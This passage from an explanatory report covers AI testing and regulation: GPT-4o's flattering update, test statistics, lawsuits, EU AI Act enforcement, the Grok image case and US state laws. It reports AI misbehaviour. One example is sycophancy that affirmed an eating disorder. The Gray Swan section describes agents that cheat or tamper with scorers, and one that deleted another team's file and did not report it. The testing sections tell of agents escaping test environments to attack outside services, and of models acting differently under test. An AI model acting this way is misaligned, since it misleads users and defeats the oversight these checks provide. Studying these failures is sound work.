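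An invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives honest criticism 8 points and praise 6, while user feedback gives criticism 4 and praise 8. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for the rest, criticism wins by 7.2 to 6.4. If a change lowers the main signal's share to 70%, criticism still wins, by 6.8 to 6.6. But if a second change lowers it to 60%, praise wins by 6.8 to 6.4.

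OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment in which staff removed the changes one at a time, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

### The checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
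| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus sensitive subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Hands-on sessions with expert staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

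OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable test results and the unease of a few experienced people. It released the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The trial was poor at detecting flattery because it used some of the same evidence as the training. If users click thumbs-up more often when a model praises them, training on those clicks produces more praise, and a trial that counts the clicks then shows an improvement. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this error.

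### Five days in use

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints about flattery and some more worrying replies. In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI said the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

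By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could do this because ChatGPT runs on a hosted model. Restoring the old version was also safer than retraining the new one, which might not have removed the fault.

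OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that fabrication, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trial had gone well. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

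These were promises, not legal duties like those the EU AI Act imposes. One planned remedy also led to a new fault. OpenAI wanted to let users choose among several default personalities, and one of the styles it later offered, "Nerdy", produced most of the goblins described earlier.

Sycophancy is still common, as the FIGS conversation test showed. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes Stanford research on how the documented weaknesses of language models change over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including sycophancy. Knowing about a fault and having a test for it are evidently not always enough to remove it.

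### Whose intuition failed

OpenAI's staff misjudged the update even though they knew far more about language models than the public does. They tested for the failures they expected, such as wrong answers in mathematics or help for a malicious user. Neither kind of test checks whether a model flatters someone who sincerely wants an opinion on a business plan, because that person is not malicious and the question has no single correct answer. The staff knew that a model could flatter such a person, but they had no test for it that could stop a release.

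The testers who thought the model felt slightly off came closest to the truth. OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to them, but that is easier to say in hindsight. One correct warning is weak evidence that the testers can tell good updates from bad ones. They may have similar doubts about good updates, and neither account gives the number of earlier doubts that proved groundless. If testers doubted half of all updates, regardless of quality, heeding them would block half of the good ones.

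Users also disagreed about the model. Those in the trial liked it, but others complained almost at once. This may be because people rate one answer at a time. A user may enjoy praise for one poem, but has to submit several to discover that the model praises them all. In its first account, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

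The number of users probably mattered as well. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 of them had noticed the flattery and complained publicly, there would have been 50,000 complaints. A trial with 10,000 users would have produced about one complaint, which staff could easily have dismissed.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations, all independent of one another, and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians often set this probability to 5%:

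(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This is the "rule of three", which also gives the 1% limit for the tax chatbot's 300 correct answers. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

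A limit of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a product with millions of users. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 97% chance of being missed by a test of 3,000 conversations (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97), but it will occur about 100 times a day if there are 10 million conversations daily.

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure. An automatic grader could read that many conversations, but it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one good conversation in 1,000, staff would have to search through about 300 false alarms to find roughly three real failures.

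GPT-4o's fault was not rare, so this arithmetic does not explain what happened to it. Suppose the model flattered users in one conversation out of five. The probability of seeing no flattery in 30 conversations would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. A test that small would have been enough to find the fault if someone had scored the answers for flattery.

The rule of three covers only the failures that graders recognise. If they recognise a fraction s of them, the limit on the true failure rate becomes

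p ≈ 3 / (n · s)

If graders notice one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean trials put the limit at 1% instead of 0.1%. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, s is zero and no number of trials sets a limit. OpenAI's release tests were close to this situation for sycophancy, so running more of the same tests would not have found it.

### Why conversations are not independent trials

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that, as with coin tosses, the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. Conversations with a chatbot violate the second assumption because the model's earlier answers become part of the text it responds to. Once it has agreed with a false claim, it is more likely to build on it.

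In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a language model play a persistent but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The conversations used 100 questions with false assumptions and 100 unethical requests. All seven models tested, four of them commercial, gave in more often as conversations grew longer. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in. A simulated user that adapted to the model's replies exposed more failures than a prepared script. A developer who runs 3,000 one-question tests therefore learns little about how a model will behave twenty turns into an argument.

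Separate conversations can also affect one another, because many products remember their users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of chat history from 38 people to measure how what a product remembers about a user changes a model's answers. Profiles drawn from users' histories had the largest effect, raising excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied with the model and the type of information. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

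Failures also cluster around particular questions, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on simple ones. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials by asking 100 questions 30 times each. If the model nearly always gets the same result when a question is repeated, the developer effectively has only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

An average can hide a serious risk to a few people. Suppose a fault affects only one user in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual belief that the model keeps confirming, and occurs in one in 100 of that person's conversations. If everyone uses the product equally, the fault occurs in one in 100,000 conversations overall, but an affected user who has 100 conversations has a 63% chance of encountering it. Testing with typical users would do little to protect this person.

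People can also start using a chatbot in new ways after its developers have written the tests. In May 2025, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so their good results may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

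### Public tests of released models

Test results no longer have to come only from developers. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 kinds of safety test. One of these is a test for sycophancy, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new models and keeps the questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

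One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them, and how often they cross a boundary to reach their goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

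| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores is less certain. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each version of a scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. That average could mean that it cheats occasionally in many scenarios or almost every time in one. A company choosing an agent would want to know which, because if the cheating is confined to one kind of task, the company might be able to avoid using the agent for it.

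Even if a model behaved well in all 25 scenarios, it might still cheat in up to about 12% of other tasks. This limit comes from the rule of three (3/25) and assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the tasks the model would meet at work.

Attackers can also exploit a low failure rate by trying many times. In a public competition Gray Swan held in November 2026, people tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers learn from their failures, so a determined one may need fewer attempts.

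Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that it publishes the results for each model and test environment, so outsiders can check the averages but not whether the private questions are good.

Such a tracker would probably have caught a model as flattering as the April update if Gray Swan had tested it. But OpenAI had changed GPT-4o without giving it a new name or announcing the update in advance. Testers who examine a model at release can miss a change like that unless the provider reports it or they retest the model regularly.

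Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A developer who runs dangerous tests before release therefore has to contain the model during them.

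### What the lawsuits allege

Some of the people who now accuse OpenAI of releasing an unsafe product allege harms much worse than flattery. *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that lawyers filed seven suits in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

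The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and several other companies to demand stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*).

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the state accused the company and its chief executive of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that they ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company and played down ChatGPT's dangerous errors.

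On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states use the same outside lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The complaints therefore do not represent eight independent investigations. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

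The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. They also object to the company's agents, as the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates.

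OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take a break and model safeguards suited to a user's age. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Most of these measures protect children, but the allegation about delusions also concerns adults.

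The states still have to prove these accusations. OpenAI has admitted that one update flattered users and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, but not that it designed ChatGPT to exploit people's trust or that the product caused anyone's delusions. The April update was in general use for less than a week, so it cannot account for harm over a longer period. It is most clearly relevant to the suits because, after May 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that ChatGPT might flatter people in harmful ways.

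Individual cases do not show how often ChatGPT causes delusions. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops a delusion each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million users, that would be 50,000 people a year, and many of them would probably discuss their delusions with ChatGPT. Some might have become just as ill without ChatGPT, while others might have recovered if the model had not kept agreeing with them. A reader can see in a chat log that the model encouraged a false belief, but usually cannot tell what would have happened otherwise.

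The states may not need to settle that question. Florida is relying on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and Newsroom America compares the newer suits to consumer protection cases that won $942 million from Meta. Such cases depend largely on what a company told its customers and what it knew at the time. A state could therefore win by showing that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe despite knowing of serious risks, even if the court never established how many delusions ChatGPT caused.

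Better evidence could come from the kind of trial that misled OpenAI in April 2025. If a developer randomly assigns users to a more or less agreeable version, later differences between the groups are probably due to the model. Researchers would have to follow both groups for months and measure their beliefs and health instead of their clicks. Knowingly giving people a model that might make them ill would be unethical, but a developer could compare its current version with one trained to flatter less.

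## The EU AI Act and models already on the market

OpenAI decided for itself which tests the April update had to pass. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, now limits that freedom for developers who offer powerful models in the EU by requiring them to test the models and reduce certain risks. Since 2 August 2026, it has also allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to restrict or recall a model that people already use.

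### What providers have to do

Much of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but Chapter V covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. These include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under Article 53, providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

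Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models' abilities could lead to serious harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

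The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before anyone knows how the model behaves. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, since newer models often match older ones with less training.

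The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a provider decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit, and reports the results to the AI Office. After release, it has to keep monitoring the model. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days.

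According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign, in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. This extension covers GPT-4o, but few of the leading models of late 2026 are that old. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53, but not from those on copyright and training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers have the same duties as providers of hosted models, even though they cannot recall copies that users have downloaded.

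The stricter rules don't cover many of the failures that ordinary users encounter. Under the Code, every signatory must examine four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Providers are also expected to look for others, so a company might have to consider flattery that damaged the mental health of many users. An invented court citation is very unlikely to count as a systemic risk. Someone who hears that the EU requires safety tests for chatbots would therefore be wrong to conclude that their answers have become reliable, because the tests are meant to assess systemic risks.

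### From a question to a recall

Suppose hospitals report that a popular hosted model has begun helping criminals break into their networks. Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, although national authorities can ask it to act. Its AI Office would probably begin with an informal conversation. The Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and uses its formal powers only when they are not enough.

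Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information, such as the results of a provider's own tests of its model's hacking ability. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the provider for not answering, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

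The next step is *Article 93*, under which the European Commission may request three kinds of measure from a provider. It can tell the provider to comply with its basic duties. It can require measures to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also have the provider restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

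The Act's term "recall" comes from product safety, where it usually means that customers return a faulty product. For a hosted model, a recall would mean switching off access for people in the EU. Withdrawal would stop the provider from offering the model to new customers. A restriction could be narrower still, perhaps removing one version or function.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a company also risks a fine if it gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. So a provider cannot safely ignore what Article 93 calls a "request".

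### The position in December 2026

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act but not these powers. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

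The AI Office is small for its task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. National governments, which will enforce many of the rules on high-risk uses, are behind schedule. Only eight of the 27 had named their single point of contact to the Commission by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

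The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

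A series of incidents during tests, including the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, brought pressure for stronger action. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Virkkunen announced more requests for information. The AI Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

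Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the Commission's view that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replies that the Act is product legislation whose powers depend on a product being on the market, and that it is unclear how they apply to a model still in testing. The dispute matters less for models that people already use, because they are plainly on the market. Even for these models, enforcement in the first four months did not publicly go beyond questions and tests.

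### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is an example of a hosted chatbot that was already in wide use when authorities confronted it. X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had built Grok into its service. xAI launched an image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). Users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users made this way and spread on X.

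| Date | What happened | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | xAI launches image editing | 0 |
| 5–11 January 2026 | X limits image editing to paying subscribers | 7–13 |
| 14 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | 16 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens an investigation | 28 |
| 26 March | A Dutch court prohibits the images | 87 |
| 2 December | The EU ban on such AI systems takes effect | 338 |

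The European Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for models. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists the duties at issue. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. They must also send the Commission a separate assessment before adding a feature that critically changes those risks. A breach can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for model providers. As of 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open.

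X had changed the product twice before the Commission opened its case, so the case cannot have caused those changes. The threat of action may have contributed. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) mentions bans and warnings by several governments, and California announced an investigation on the same day as the second change. Bad publicity and fear of losing advertisers could have had the same effect.

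The changes were also incomplete. X blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* found that the rules differed depending on whether a user tagged the Grok account in a post or opened the Grok tab. TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that users could easily get around the restriction.

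The Dutch nonprofit Offlimits, which combats online sexual abuse, thought regulators were too slow and sued. Shortly before the hearing, it used Grok to make a video of an undressed person, and the court agreed that this cast reasonable doubt on whether X's measures worked (The Brussels Times, *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, 2026). On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court prohibited Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their consent and from producing child sexual abuse material there. It also ordered X not to offer Grok on its platform while Grok could still be used to make the illegal images (European Audiovisual Observatory).

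This was a preliminary injunction in a civil case, and Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls it the first of its kind in Europe against an AI image generator. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each. The total could therefore reach €30 million after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order works worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives and so cannot treat Dutch residents differently. That is the winning side's interpretation, and X could try to satisfy the court by adding such a check.

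The video shows why an order to fix a model differs from an order to replace a car's brakes. X had announced a repair, but Offlimits later found a request that still worked. A regulator that requires a safety measure therefore has to test the result itself, with requests the company did not think of. The Dutch order allowed for this. Whether Grok could stay on X depended on what people could still do with it, regardless of the measures X had installed.

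### Whether developers can mark their own work

One objection to the EU's approach is that it relies on companies to find their own faults. Under the AI Act, the provider runs the main tests, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its own incidents. X's experience under the Digital Services Act suggests that this can fail even if a company fakes no tests. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

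In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. Soares reports that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the AI Act required, as the Commission has acknowledged. Outside researchers published the details in September. A regulator that relies on companies to report incidents will miss those they overlook or prefer not to disclose.

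Defenders of the Act can answer that the company's tests are only the starting point. The AI Office can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). ENISA's tests show that EU bodies can get access to leading models, and the possibility of a fine for misleading answers gives companies a reason to be honest. Regulators have also challenged a company's account of its own risks. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But that investigation began in April 2024, and a leading language model would have had several successors before even the preliminary finding.

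The answer is convincing for dangers that experts already know how to test for, such as help with cyberattacks, but weaker for faults nobody expects. An independent evaluator who checked GPT-4o only for dangerous abilities would have missed its flattery, as OpenAI did. Users noticed both the flattery and Grok's images within days, so for unexpected faults the AI Office's new complaint channel may be more useful than its evaluators, though thirty-six people would then have to find the serious complaints.

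### The price of a recall

The other objection is that the Commission will never dare to recall a popular model. Switching off a hosted model is technically easy, and OpenAI took about a day to replace the April update with the previous version. But a recall that leaves customers without a replacement would disrupt companies that had built products on the model and anger people who rely on it and have noticed nothing wrong. The disruption and anger grow with the number of users, as does the harm that a fault can do.

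A recall would also draw opposition from abroad, since most of the leading providers are American. In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and the US government said it would join X's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). A recall of ChatGPT would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Vergnolle fears that if the Commission cannot act decisively even on child sexual abuse images, where the illegality is clearest, it will achieve little on disputed harms such as disinformation.

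If companies share this doubt, the power to recall a model deters them much less, and fines may not make up for it. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion earns an extra €500 million by releasing a model without proper safeguards. If it sees a 50% chance of the maximum fine of €600 million, it expects to lose €300 million, so it still expects to profit from breaking the rules. The possibility of losing the European market for a few months could easily make the release unprofitable, but only if the company believes the Commission would order a recall.

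Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers are sufficient and that the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. The US government's suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June gives his argument some support, because it shows that a government will sometimes accept such disruption. However, the people who lost access were foreigners, while the Commission would be taking a tool away from Europeans.

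The Commission also has less disruptive options than a full recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could restrict a model's access to the internet until its provider has dealt with a safety problem. He also doubts that removing a model achieves much by itself, because the provider can say it has shut that model down and switched to another. A narrower order would leave most users with a working product, so the Commission could threaten it more credibly. The order would also have to cover the provider's next model, or the provider could escape it with an ordinary update.

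## Testing under US state laws, company commitments and bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on AI model safety comparable to the EU's AI Act. California and New York have passed their own laws, and six companies have made voluntary commitments to President Trump. Members of Congress have made three proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none has passed.

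### California's SB 53

California lawmakers first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, it would have required extensive testing before and after release, a way to shut a model down, and incident reports within 72 hours. The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care, although the law firm says it imposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

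The law he signed a year later, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It does not require any particular tests or a shutdown mechanism.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model can fall under the EU's stricter rules but not California's law. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

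A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a company that had none can comply by reporting that.

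The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

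Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that kills or injures someone
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely (unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it).

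The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An invented court citation or a chatbot that flatters users would not count as a reportable incident.

California's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The law gives no state agency the power to recall a model or order a repair.

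Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting AI development. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, finds that it matches them only partly or vaguely, and asks whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk.

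Disclosure has some value because outsiders can read a company's framework and notice that it ignores a danger. But no Californian agency can make the company test for that danger. Evidence gathering also depends on companies reporting their incidents, which OpenAI failed to do in the RubyGems case.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, she did so on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

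New York's RAISE Act covers powerful models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. As in California, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, but the law doesn't require outside testing of their models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment narrowed the definition of a large developer, which is now based on revenue instead of the computing power a company uses.

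New York differs most in its deadline for disclosing incidents. Developers must do so within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules.

An incident can be over before even a 72-hour reporting deadline passes. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within about two days of recognising the problem. If such a law had existed and had covered flattery, the company could have removed the fault first and still reported it on time. A report made after the fault is removed can only help a regulator prevent later ones.

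The report can be short. According to IRMI, which publishes information on insurance and risk, it contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only the attorney general can sue under the act. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

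### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

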